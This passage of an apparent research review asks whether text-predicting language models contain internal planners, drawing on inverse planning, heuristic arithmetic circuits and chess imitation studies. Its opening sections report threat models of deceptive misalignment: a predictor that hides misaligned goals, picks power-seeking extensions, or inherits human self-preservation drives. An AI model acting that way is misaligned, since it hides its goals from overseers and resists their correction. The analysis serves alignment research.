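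Hubinger and colleagues also describe several ways the argument could fail:

- The model has to know which data it is predicting, for example whatever appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. Its training doesn't settle how to extend this to new cases, and specifying the right extension takes extra bits. A deceptive agent could simply choose whichever extension gave it the most power, so it might turn out to be simpler after all.
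- People plan for the long term, so a model that predicts them well needs machinery for long-term planning. Gradient descent might repurpose that machinery, especially during reinforcement learning. A model might begin by predicting a very helpful person and later lose everything about that person except the planning.
- A predictor might search internally for programs that solve some difficult problem and end up running a harmful one. An agent that shared our values would try to avoid this, but a predictor has no reason to.
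- A model that manages its own computing resources might start to treat the rest of the world as one of them. Cohen and Hutter's argument about the simpler model gives some reason to doubt this, but Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be very hard to rule out by observing behaviour.

The second item comes closest to the inner optimizer view, and Hubinger and colleagues don't say how likely it is without reinforcement learning. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) reports that in early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from pretraining alone at 5 to 10%. By November 2025 he had lowered it to 1 to 5%, because pretrained models had remained predictors despite a great deal of scaling. That record is reasonable evidence against goals that interfere with prediction, but weaker evidence against deception, since a deceptive model would also predict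 well.

Hubinger was more worried about later training. His 2024 estimates were 10 to 15% for reinforcement learning that accidentally selects a misaligned character, and 20 to 25% for reinforcement learning on long tasks that reward gaining resources and influence. In the first case, a weak predictor imitates a superintelligent AI poorly, so training is unlikely to select that character. Hubinger expects such characters to do better in training as the underlying predictor improves, and some may be good at hiding their misalignment.

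### Training that ignores consequences

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson, Cohen and colleagues (2026) try to turn the contained planning view into a design for a predictor that can forecast other agents' plans and deceptions without choosing its forecasts for the effects those forecasts would have. They don't claim that ordinary language models already work this way, and they think pretraining on human text plausibly leads models to imitate human drives, including self-preservation.

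They propose two main changes. First, the training data would record most text as something a person said. A sentence in which someone begs not to die would then be evidence about that person, and the predictor would not learn to produce such sentences itself. Second, developers would never reward or select a predictor because of what happened after they deployed it. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training would not favour answers with particular effects.

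Bengio and colleagues then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group randomly initialized predictors by loss and define R as the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly judging the steps of a harmful plan to be safe. They answer the worry about an inner optimizer the same way, since it too would have to produce this rare pattern of errors.

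The bound is only useful if C is small, which they argue but don't prove. They reason that training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors, so any increase would have to be accidental. But if predicting people builds planning machinery that gradient descent can easily repurpose, such accidents may be more common than they expect. They suggest checking for this by comparing predictors with similar losses and testing whether gradients or other features visible to the training process predict dangerous behaviour.

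The guarantee covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to use it inside an agent with tools, but leave the safety of such agents to future work.

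## The view that planners can be predicted without running their planning

The inner optimizer view and the contained planning view both assume that training on human text produces a planner somewhere in the network. Defenders of the shortcut view think habits and patterns usually make a planner unnecessary.

### Predicting people from their goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a method of prediction he calls the intentional stance. You treat something as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want. You then predict that it will do whatever furthers its goals, given its beliefs. You start by assuming perfect rationality and revise this downward where necessary.

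Dennett imagines a contest between a person and a Martian who predicts events by calculating the motion of every particle. Both overhear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone with someone who is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The person predicts that a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. The driver has to plan a route and a stop at a shop, but the person can predict the arrival without thinking about either.

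The method works less well for details. Dennett admits that we can't use it to predict the "exact sequence of words" in a politician's speech, although we may be able to predict confidently that the politician will side with the unions. He counts this as a strength, because a prediction that leaves out the details doesn't depend on them. But a language model's loss depends on the exact sequence of words.

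The intentional stance can narrow the options. Dennett notes that a chess player typically has very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen sensible ones. Suppose there are 30 legal moves and six sensible ones. A predictor that spreads its probability evenly over all 30 has a log loss of 4.9 bits, and one that spreads it evenly over the six has a log loss of 2.6 bits if the player chooses one of them. But the predictor has to find those six moves first. The last step of Dennett's method is "a little practical reasoning" from the agent's beliefs and desires, and in chess this reasoning is planning. A predictor using the intentional stance therefore avoids planning only when the goal makes the action obvious, or when it already knows what people with that goal do.

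Yudkowsky's passenger can predict arriving at the airport without doing any planning or foreseeing any of the turns. *Belief in Intelligence* also gives an example from chess. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the world champion Garry Kasparov from a lesser grandmaster by their moves. He would guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. But he can still predict that Kasparov, the better player, will win.

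A game has three possible results, so learning the result in advance provides at most 1.6 bits of information about the moves. Even an ideal predictor couldn't reduce its average loss over a whole game by more than that. If the two players made 80 moves between them and the predictor's loss was 2.6 bits per move, its total loss would be about 207 bits.

Yudkowsky also mentions a different kind of shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, you can predict which face will show after 100 minutes without imagining 100 turns, because an even number of turns leaves the coin as it was. The same rule gives the coin's state at every minute in between. Predicting text well with a shortcut would require something similar for planners, a way to get each step as well as the outcome with little computation.

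### Two destinations

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. Inverse planning means inferring an agent's goal from its actions by asking which goal would make those actions sensible. The observer works out how likely the actions would be under each possible goal, then applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

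The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the observer rescales the results to add up to 1. To predict the next action, the observer averages the action's probability over the possible goals, giving more weight to the more likely goals.

Suppose the walker in the hedge maze is heading for either a café or a library, and the onlooker initially considers them equally likely. At each of the next few junctions, a walker who wants the café goes east with probability 0.8, and a walker who wants the library goes east with probability 0.1. After one step east, the probability that the walker wants the café is

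(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

After a second step east, it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.01), or 0.985. The predicted chance of a third step east is then 0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.1, or 0.79.

After two steps, the onlooker is almost certain of the destination but gives the next step only a 79% chance. The onlooker's losses on the three steps are 1.15, 0.47 and 0.34 bits. Someone who knew from the start that the walker wanted the café would lose 0.32 bits on each. The onlooker's total loss can't exceed that person's by more than 1 bit, however long the walk, because 1 bit is enough to specify one of two equally likely destinations.

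Knowing the route to the café improves prediction far more. Suppose each junction has four exits, and the walker takes the best one 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three with equal probability. An onlooker who knows the destination but has no idea which exit is best loses 2 bits at every junction. One who also knows the best exit loses 1.04 bits on average. Over 100 junctions, the difference is about 96 bits.

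In the first example, the figures 0.8 and 0.1 contain the knowledge of which step serves each goal. Baker and colleagues get such figures from a planner, which calculates the cost of reaching the goal from each square and makes cheaper routes more likely:

P(action) ∝ e^(β × value)

The value is minus the expected number of steps needed to reach the goal after taking that action, and a higher β means the walker chooses the best action more reliably. If the café is due east across open ground, a step in any other direction adds two steps to the journey. With a β of about 1.24, the walker goes east with probability 0.8. The observer has to repeat the planning for the library and anywhere else the walker might be going, so inverse planning can require more planning than the walker did.

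Baker and colleagues also mention earlier systems that avoided this work by using probabilities that their designers either specified in advance or estimated from a large dataset of observed actions. For example, an onlooker who has watched enough people walk to the café can count how many went east at this junction.

### Planning done in advance

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two ways of solving problems. Direct optimization computes a solution to each new problem, as a chess program does when it searches through moves and replies. Amortized optimization uses a dataset of solved problems to learn a mapping from problems to solutions, then applies that mapping to new problems. Building the dataset and learning the mapping may take a lot of computation, but each answer afterwards takes little. Amortized planning applies this method to an agent's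 choices.

On the shortcut view, a predictor can learn the results of planning from training text written by people who have already done it. Chess players have written about openings that work, and tenants about ways of getting landlords to reply. The predictor is like someone watching a walker in a maze where gardeners have worked out the quickest way to the café from every junction and put up signposts. The onlooker can read the walker's likely next step from a signpost without examining the rest of the maze. The step still depends on planning, but the gardeners did that planning earlier.

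A network that predicts a planner's choices only from cues doesn't compare options, so it isn't an optimizer in the sense the inner optimizer view requires, even if its output looks purposeful. Networks that play strong chess without a search program are possible examples.

Amortized planning has limits. Millidge points out that a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, while one that relies on amortized planning has to see millions of games. Millidge also doubts that current networks can generalize very far beyond their training data. If gardeners move a hedge in a maze, some signposts will be wrong, but someone who plans a route from the new layout can still find the way.

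The two methods can also work together. The Go program AlphaGo searches, but it uses learned judgments to decide where to start searching and how to evaluate positions. People seem to combine them too, acting mostly on habit but planning when a task is new and difficult.

Millidge allows that training a network to map problems to solutions might create a direct optimizer inside it, because the best way to predict the solution to some problems may be to solve them. A reader of Millidge's post argued that language models probably already do something close to search, since they imitate goal-driven people so well. Another reader replied that, with so much training, the models could have learned rules of thumb that produce goal-directed behaviour without search. The second reader is right that this is possible, but that doesn't settle which method the models use.

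### Many local rules

Some of the best evidence for the shortcut view comes from arithmetic, a simpler task than planning. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. They wanted to know what ordinary pretraining produces, so they gave the models no extra arithmetic training.

A child might solve a subtraction problem column by column, borrowing a ten. Nikankin and colleagues found that the language models they studied instead use a set of simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each middle and later layer are enough for good performance. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it. For example, one responds to subtractions whose answers lie between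 150 and 180.

The rules can identify the answer together, even if none does so alone. Suppose one rule favours whole numbers from 150 to 180, which leaves 31 candidates. A rule favouring even answers reduces these to 16, and a rule favouring answers that end in 8 leaves only 158, 168 and 178. Another rule about the range could then pick out 158. The real neurons raise the scores of likely answers rather than eliminating the others, but the principle is similar. Such rules can also combine to solve problems that were not in the network's training data, so the network does more than memorize answers.

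Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as following recognizable rules. When they switched off the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the relevant problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. They also tested copies of the model Pythia saved at different stages of training. In each copy, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. This suggests that the rules had not replaced an earlier, more general algorithm.

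More recent models also seem to use local rules. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models' answers fit better with weighing two separate clues (which number is larger and which unit is larger) than with converting both lengths to the same unit. The clues conflict in this example, and the models make more mistakes when conflicting clues nearly cancel out.

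Sasaki and colleagues measured what accounted for the strength of one Qwen3 model's preferences when it compared metric lengths. Across all questions, the true difference between the lengths accounted for 69% of the variation, and the directions of the two clues accounted for 82%. When the lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference accounted for only 2%, and the clues for 76%.

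Neither task involves planning, so a network could use local rules for arithmetic and still search when predicting a planner. But subtraction has a short, exact algorithm, and these networks learned a collection of rules anyway. If training didn't produce column subtraction, we should be less confident that it produces a general search procedure. This is only moderate evidence, because Llama 3 receives each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, while the column method needs separate digits.

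Other experiments have found more general procedures. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, learned two ways of sorting lists, only one of which also worked on longer lists. The paper cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that transformers able to handle longer inputs often contain compact programs sufficient to explain their behaviour.

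*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studied networks trained to determine whether a set of links connects two points, a task closer to finding a route through a maze. The networks learned an algorithm when most training examples were within their capacity and some were right at its limit. When the training data included examples beyond that limit, they relied too much on heuristics. Human writing includes many plans that took hours to make, so if this result applies to language models, those plans may encourage them to rely on heuristics.

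### Scripts for purposeful behaviour

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested shortcuts for predicting agents that move around and do tasks. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts. For example, people at a pedestrian crossing wait for the green light and then go, so you can predict what someone there will do without knowing where they are heading.

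The ROTE system uses a language model to write short Python programs that could explain an agent's behaviour so far, and weights them with Bayes' rule, much as inverse planning weights goals. In one example, a simulated household robot picks up a toy and might take it to the bedroom to put it away or place it on a living-room chair. After the robot puts the toy on a chair, ROTE gives most weight to a program for bringing toys to chairs and uses it to predict the robot's next actions.

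ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than competing methods, which included inverse planning and a network trained to copy actions. It also predicted human players' moves in a simple grid world about as accurately as people did. Jha and colleagues argue that inverse planning needs too much computation when it makes a prediction, and that copying actions needs too much data.

This is good evidence that scripts can predict purposeful behaviour with little compute, but it doesn't show that the predictions involve no planning. Hand-written programs produced the agents' behaviour in the main grid-world tests, which favours a method that looks for programs. Some of those programs searched for paths, and Python scripts can also contain a search. Because a language model writes the scripts, the method may depend on whatever language models do internally to make sense of goals.

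### Familiar and unfamiliar plans

Baker and colleagues also compared inverse planning with a shortcut, which assumes that an agent's goal is whatever it most recently moved towards. They showed people animations of an agent in a maze and asked how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked places. The shortcut's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the best inverse planning model.

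In another experiment, people watched an agent make one or more journeys and then judged which route it would take from a new starting point. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.54 with the predictions of an extended version of the shortcut and 0.96 with those of the best inverse planning model. These figures don't measure how well either model predicts real walkers, but they show that a shortcut can closely match a planning model on ordinary paths and do much worse in a new situation.

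Next-token training scores each step, so how well shortcuts work depends on how often an author's next step resembles what others have done for similar reasons. A tenant's request for a repair probably reads much like other tenants' requests, so a predictor can learn most of it from those. A programmer tracking down an unusual bug may write a line that depends on an hour of reasoning about that particular program. Nobody has done that reasoning before, so its result isn't in the training text. A predictor that can't do the reasoning has to divide its probability among many plausible lines.

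Shortcuts therefore save more when a plan is habitual than when it is novel. But even novel plans have many familiar parts. The programmer will probably print some intermediate values and undo recent changes, as other programmers do. Running a planner helps only when the new part of the plan affects the next token in a way that can't be predicted from the familiar parts.

We don't know how much of the loss comes from such tokens. Their share may grow as models improve, since a strong predictor has already learned most of the habitual steps. As the number of special rules grows, a shared planner might eventually have a shorter description than the rules do. So the shortcut view is more convincing about most of what current predictors do than about what the best possible predictor would do.

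### Evidence for shortcuts

Researchers could test this view by describing a familiar situation, changing one fact so that the usual action no longer serves the person's goal, and asking a model to predict what the person will do. If models register the change but still often predict the usual action, and people don't behave that way, the result would favour the view that models rely on shortcuts. If models predict equally well in familiar and altered situations, the result would suggest that they work out the consequences.

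Errors alone wouldn't show that an agent follows local rules instead of planning, because a planner that can look only a few steps ahead also makes mistakes. Researchers would need to vary the length of the plan separately from how unfamiliar the situation is. A limited planner should do worse as plans get longer, while a collection of local rules should do worse as situations become less familiar, even when the plan is short. Chess is convenient for testing this because researchers can measure how much calculation a move requires and compare predictions of the moves people make.

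Evidence from inside networks could be stronger. A network that searches has to represent some actions the person doesn't take and their likely consequences. If researchers could remove that information without making the predictions worse, or account for nearly all of a network's accuracy with local rules, the shortcut view would gain considerable support. If they altered the represented consequences of a rejected action and the prediction changed as a planner's choice would, that would favour the other two views. To choose between those two, researchers would also need to know what determines the planner's goal.

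## Whether prediction demands more ability than the authors had

Yudkowsky wrote *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in April 2023 to answer people who argue that a system trained to predict human writing can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. If that argument were right, any planner inside a predictor would be at most about as good as a human planner, and it would matter much less whether predictors contain one. Yudkowsky responds mostly by listing kinds of text that are harder to predict than to write.

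### Texts that are harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky's first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The list's writer picks two primes and multiplies them. A predictor reading left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. This is easy for 8,633, but no publicly known method can do it in a reasonable time when the primes have several hundred digits.

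His second example uses a hash function, which turns any string into a fixed-length string that looks random. Computing a hash is quick, but with a good hash function the only known way to recover the input is to try strings until one matches. Suppose someone picks eight random lower-case letters and prints their hash, followed by the letters. Writing this takes one hash computation. To predict the letters from the hash, a predictor may have to try all 26^8 possible strings, or about 2.1 × 10^11. Otherwise it can only spread its probability evenly over them, for a loss of log₂(26^8) = 8 × 4.70 = 37.6 bits.

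If the letters come first, nothing can predict them, so every predictor loses 37.6 bits there. But one computation then gives the hash exactly.

The two orders contain the same information, and a predictor with unlimited computing power would lose 37.6 bits in total on either. With the hash first, it would compute all 2.1 × 10^11 possible hashes in advance, then lose 37.6 bits on the hash and none on the letters. A predictor that can compute only one hash also loses 37.6 bits in total when the letters come first. When a 256-bit hash comes first, it loses 256 bits on the hash, which looks random to it, and another 37.6 on the letters, so the order alone adds 256 bits to its loss.

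Ordinary writing has milder versions of this problem. A scientist may write a paper's opening summary last, and a novelist may plant a clue in chapter two after deciding how the book ends. Yudkowsky's example is text that people polish for hours or days. With such text, the predictor has to guess from the first line onwards what the writer already knew was coming.

In other cases, writers record outcomes they did not have to predict. A researcher writing a results section copies the numbers from an instrument, and a journalist reports what happened that day. To predict the same words, a system would have to foresee the outcome of the experiment or the day's events, as the model in Yudkowsky and Soares's medical example has to guess the ammonia level.

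Yudkowsky also argues that making a mistake takes no skill, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make may take a detailed understanding of that person. He compares a predictor to an actress who can convincingly play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. In his most extreme example, someone makes up nonsense words, any of which would be right, and a mind that has read the speaker's whole social media history gives the next one, "mongo", a probability of 20%.

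Yudkowsky had earlier put the point more strongly, in a passage quoted in Eli's personal notes. He claimed that exact imitation is in general "a bigger ask than superior capability". For example, he argued that building a Go program that beats the master Shuusaku would be easier than building one whose play a scholar couldn't distinguish from Shuusaku's. This may be true of exact imitation, but next-token training gives partial credit. A predictor that gives Shuusaku's actual move a probability of 30% has a fairly low loss on that move and might still be a much weaker player than he was.

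### Kulveit's objection

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit agreed that the prediction task can demand more than human ability. But Yudkowsky ends the essay by arguing that networks are unlikely to think like people because their task is harder than being a person, and Kulveit thought this argument was invalid.

Kulveit first objected that the comparison is ill-formed. Part of what a brain does is predict what the senses will report. Predicting every signal from a retina perfectly would be about as hard as predicting every word on the internet perfectly, since some retinas belong to physicists looking at data from particle colliders. To compare the two tasks, we have to specify how well each must be done, and then neither is clearly harder. People predict their senses well enough to live as people but couldn't predict text as well as GPT-4, and GPT-4 couldn't do the prediction that living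 as a person requires.

Kulveit's other objection, which matters more for whether predictors contain planners, is that what a loss function would reward is weak evidence of what a limited system will learn. People would gain a great deal from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but we can infer almost nothing from this about how people think. A predictor with limited computation has to use it where it reduces the loss most. Kulveit thought that the simplest way to predict someone's systematic errors would often be to run something like the process that produces them, and that trying to predict random errors would usually be a waste. The point about systematic errors gives some support to the view that predictors simulate people, though because simulation is often the simplest method and not because the task is so hard.

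One commenter illustrated the objection with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move before you play. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in a sense the game is extremely difficult. But a program trained on it might learn no cryptography and win a third of its games.

Yudkowsky replied that he was answering people who think training on human text can't produce abilities that humans lack. He agreed that the comparison Kulveit criticized would be false, and said he hadn't meant to make it. In a later discussion, he confirmed a reader's suggestion that he meant only that the task leaves room to improve beyond human level, as chess and calculating the digits of pi do.

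Read this way, the claim is correct, and it refutes the argument that training on human text limits a model to human ability. But Kulveit was right that the essay's last step doesn't follow. Many tasks leave room for superhuman performance, but we can't infer from this which abilities a particular network will acquire, or whether planning will be one of them. A reviewer of the essay made the related point that when we ask whether networks think differently from people, it matters more that their task is different than that it is harder.

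### People and models at the same game

By 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read passages from the web one token at a time and guess each token before seeing it. They got 29% of 18,530 guesses right. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 56% on the same dataset, and a model with only 125 million parameters, very small even then, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, over about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

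Part of the gap may come from the way models divide text into tokens, which is unfamiliar to people. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. In a second experiment, 54 people saw the real next token beside one that a small version of GPT-2 had generated, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. The perplexity estimated from their answers was worse than the small GPT-2's, probably in part because people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities.

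GPT-2 predicted text better than people do, though it wrote much less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor needs the odds of all the plausible ones. Knowing how common thousands of rare names are also helps with prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can predict better than people and still plan poorly. A predictor can therefore outperform people at prediction long before it can write or plan as well as they do.

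### Harder predictions without more planning

Yudkowsky's examples are difficult for several reasons, few of which involve planning. A predictor would have to run an enormous search to recover the eight letters from their hash, testing each string against the target. A system that did this would literally meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer, since it selects among options by an internal test. But the letters were random, so no agent's goal explains them, and the search doesn't consider actions or their consequences. Predicting the results of a chemistry experiment takes knowledge of chemistry, and predicting rare names takes memory.

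Planning can also be easy to predict, as with the tenant's letter. A text's difficulty is therefore a poor guide to how much planning is needed to predict it. But some of Yudkowsky's polished texts do depend on new plans whose reasoning the author left out of the text. For these, a better planner would be a better predictor, up to the limit set by the number of serial steps in a forward pass. Within that limit, nothing in the loss function would stop the improvement at the author's level.

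### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Prediction could also lead to superhuman ability if a model trained on many people's work performs better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained networks of 50 million parameters on transcripts of games from the website Lichess, with players' ratings capped at 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. A chess rating estimates a player's strength from their results, and a higher rating means a stronger player. The networks learned to predict the next character in the transcripts, which included each game's moves and result but not the board or the ratings.

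How well such a network plays depends on how it turns probabilities into moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with the probability it predicted for that move. Lower temperatures favour the most likely moves, and near zero it almost always plays the most likely one. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of around 1,500, but at a temperature of 1, neither was rated above the strongest players in its training data.

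Zhang and colleagues prove that this had to happen at a temperature of 1, assuming that each player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. If three players would win from some position 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, a perfect imitator of all three acts like each of them a third of the time and wins 50%. Its win rate can't exceed the best player's because it is an average of all three players' rates.

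At low temperatures, the model in effect takes a majority vote. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 60% of the time and makes each of four different mistakes 10% of the time. A model that learns these odds and always plays the most likely move will play the best move every time. But if 60% of players make the same mistake and only 40% find the best move, the model will make that mistake every time and do worse than the average player. The players' mistakes must therefore be varied enough to cancel out. They needn't come from different people, since the proof also covers a single player who errs at random.

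The third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data weren't varied enough. In common positions, moves varied least in the games of players rated up to 1,500 and most in those of players rated up to 1,000. They say that a 1,000-rated player may resemble a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random mistakes. This is plausible, but both successful networks also ended up around 1,500. Perhaps a network of this size that never sees the board can't play much better than that, whatever games it is trained on.

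Low temperature helped mainly by avoiding serious mistakes in a few positions. It raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues say the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Combining different people's knowledge

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguished three ways a model can outperform the people it learns from. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each had some true beliefs and some false ones about them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

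The first way, skill denoising, is the one from the chess experiment. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, a model that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time.

Skill selection works when experts write mostly about what they know. Take a lawyer who is right about law 80% of the time and about cooking 20% of the time, and a cook with the opposite strengths. Over questions divided equally between the two subjects, each is right half the time. If the lawyer writes 90% of the text about law and the cook writes 90% of the text about cooking, a model that simply reproduces the odds in each subject is right

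0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the time. It beats both of them even at a temperature of 1. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out because it assumed that both were equally likely to write about everything. Abreu and colleagues show that, with two experts, the model can beat both only if the expert who is more likely to write about a question also tends, on average, to be better at it. In their experiments, models became nearly perfect with enough experts, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

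Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that a model will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. If the people who write most about a subject know least about it, the selection of who writes makes the model worse.

Skill generalization is harder. One expert might know where a person was born and another the currency used there, so neither can say which currency the person grew up with. Abreu and colleagues tested models on questions that required joining two such facts from different experts. A model trained on 80,000 examples that each joined two facts known to the same expert answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write down the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60% correctly. Writing down that fact splits the question into two easier ones, each of which some expert could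 answer.

None of this requires an internal planner that someone could strengthen. A model can average away errors if it has learned how often people make each move, and it can select the right expert by recognizing the subject. Combining facts takes an extra step of inference but doesn't require comparing actions. These networks may have used planning to estimate the odds in unfamiliar chess positions, but outperforming their teachers doesn't show that they did.

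The first two methods also stop helping once a model has removed the random errors and found the best author for every question. Combining skills can go further, because the combinations may include things nobody has thought of. A model that combined the strategic ideas of many authors might make better plans than any of them. But the experiments so far have only tested combining facts, and the models often failed to combine two facts in a single pass.

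### Turning the skill setting past the data

A predictor could exceed its authors by a larger margin if it learned what makes some people better than others and then extended the pattern. Chess is a simple case because some models receive the player's rating along with the moves. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a model that treats ratings as points on a scale, so it can use the fact that 1,500 is closer to 1,505 than to 2,000. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, steer a chess network with written prompts and find that its play changes continuously with the rating in the prompt. A user could enter 3,500, which is higher than any human rating.

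The effect of turning up such a setting depends on what it controls. In the inverse planning example, doubling β would make the walker in the maze take the best step 98% of the time instead of 80%. But the walker would still follow the same estimates of which way is shortest, and if those are wrong, it would take the wrong route more reliably. Turning up a setting like β only removes noise, which low temperature already does.

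A network might predict weak players by looking two moves ahead and strong players by looking four. If a higher rating made it look six moves ahead, it could find moves that no player in its training data would have found. To do this, the network would need a planner with adjustable depth and enough layers to run it at the new depth. A network that had learned separate habits for each level of play would have none for a rating of 3,500. Play that kept improving well past the best players in the data, by more than the removal of noise could explain, would therefore be good evidence for an internal planner.

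The evidence from chess so far mostly concerns skill that the network already has. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that adding a "skill vector" to a network's internal activations made it play better. The vector came from the difference between how the network represents strong and weak players. It raised the network's win rate against a weak chess program by up to 2.6 times in games that started from randomized boards, but only slightly in games from standard positions. Perhaps a randomized board looks like a game between beginners, so the network predicts beginners' moves until the vector corrects it. This would explain why the vector helps little in normal games, where the network was already using most of its skill.

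Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, describes a chess network that accepts prompts such as "You are Magnus Carlsen in his prime". Prompts can change its style, and one raised the share of games in which it castled queenside from 13% to 94%. Its strength seems harder to change. Before the style training, the network had learned from players rated at least 1,800 and scored 1,837 on a scale set by the chess program Stockfish. Badanin trained a copy further on games by players rated at least 2,200, and it reached only 1,890. The network's ratings aren't on the same scale as the players', but the small improvement suggests that its ability to find good moves limited it more than the skill of the players it learned from, and putting Carlsen's name in the prompt wouldn't remove that limit.

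Researchers have studied the same idea outside chess by training networks to imitate recorded attempts at a task, each labelled with its total score. They then request a high score and let the network act. According to *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), this reliably finds nearly the best behaviour only when actions have almost certain results and the data support the requested score. Requesting a higher score can help within a reasonable range, but in experiments in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025), extreme targets could make performance worse. The basic reason, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is that training doesn't constrain what a network does when the requested score is far above anything in its data.

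Asking a network for a high score can lead to poor play even when that score appears in the data, because the players who reached it may have been lucky. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) also discusses this problem. Suppose half the recorded players took a guaranteed 60 points, and the other half took a gamble with a one in ten chance of 100 points and otherwise nothing. Everyone who scored 100 had gambled, so a network asked for 100 points will gamble too, and will average 10 points instead of 60. The network has correctly predicted what players who scored 100 did, but a planner trying to score well would have taken the 60.

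### Authors who never existed

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more optimistic about extrapolation in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suggested asking a sufficiently good model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, a model that understood how thoughts and feelings produce behaviour in ordinary people could work out how someone with far greater mental ability would behave, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

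This might work if the model has a general understanding of how ability affects what people write, with something like an internal planner whose ability can be adjusted. But a document that claims to come from an unprecedented genius was most probably written by somebody else. If only one such document in a million were genuine, and the prompt included endorsements that were a thousand times more likely to appear with a genuine document than with a fake, the odds would still be about a thousand to one that the document was fake. The best prediction would then be an ordinary writer's idea of what a genius might say, even if the model could produce something better.

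In their 2023 work on predictive models, Hubinger and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there is no single solution. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organization, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution and began to outline one. They couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt or only its prediction of what such a report would claim. The model's additional training makes the result even harder to interpret.

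They conclude that a model which only predicts documents from the present won't show an ability that nobody today could plausibly have, even if the model has it. Asking about the future might help, but GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, including excerpts it had accepted with earlier dates. More evidence that a document is genuine might also lead a model to attribute it to an AI, which brings its own dangers.

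Cunningham suggests a way to sometimes get around the authors' limits. A model might have learned a pattern in the movements of the planets that no astronomer knows. If someone asks it where Venus will be on June 16, it should predict an astronomer's answer, including the astronomer's mistake. If the prompt is instead the beginning of a record of where observers saw Venus on June 16, the model should use the pattern, because the planet's actual position determines what comes next.

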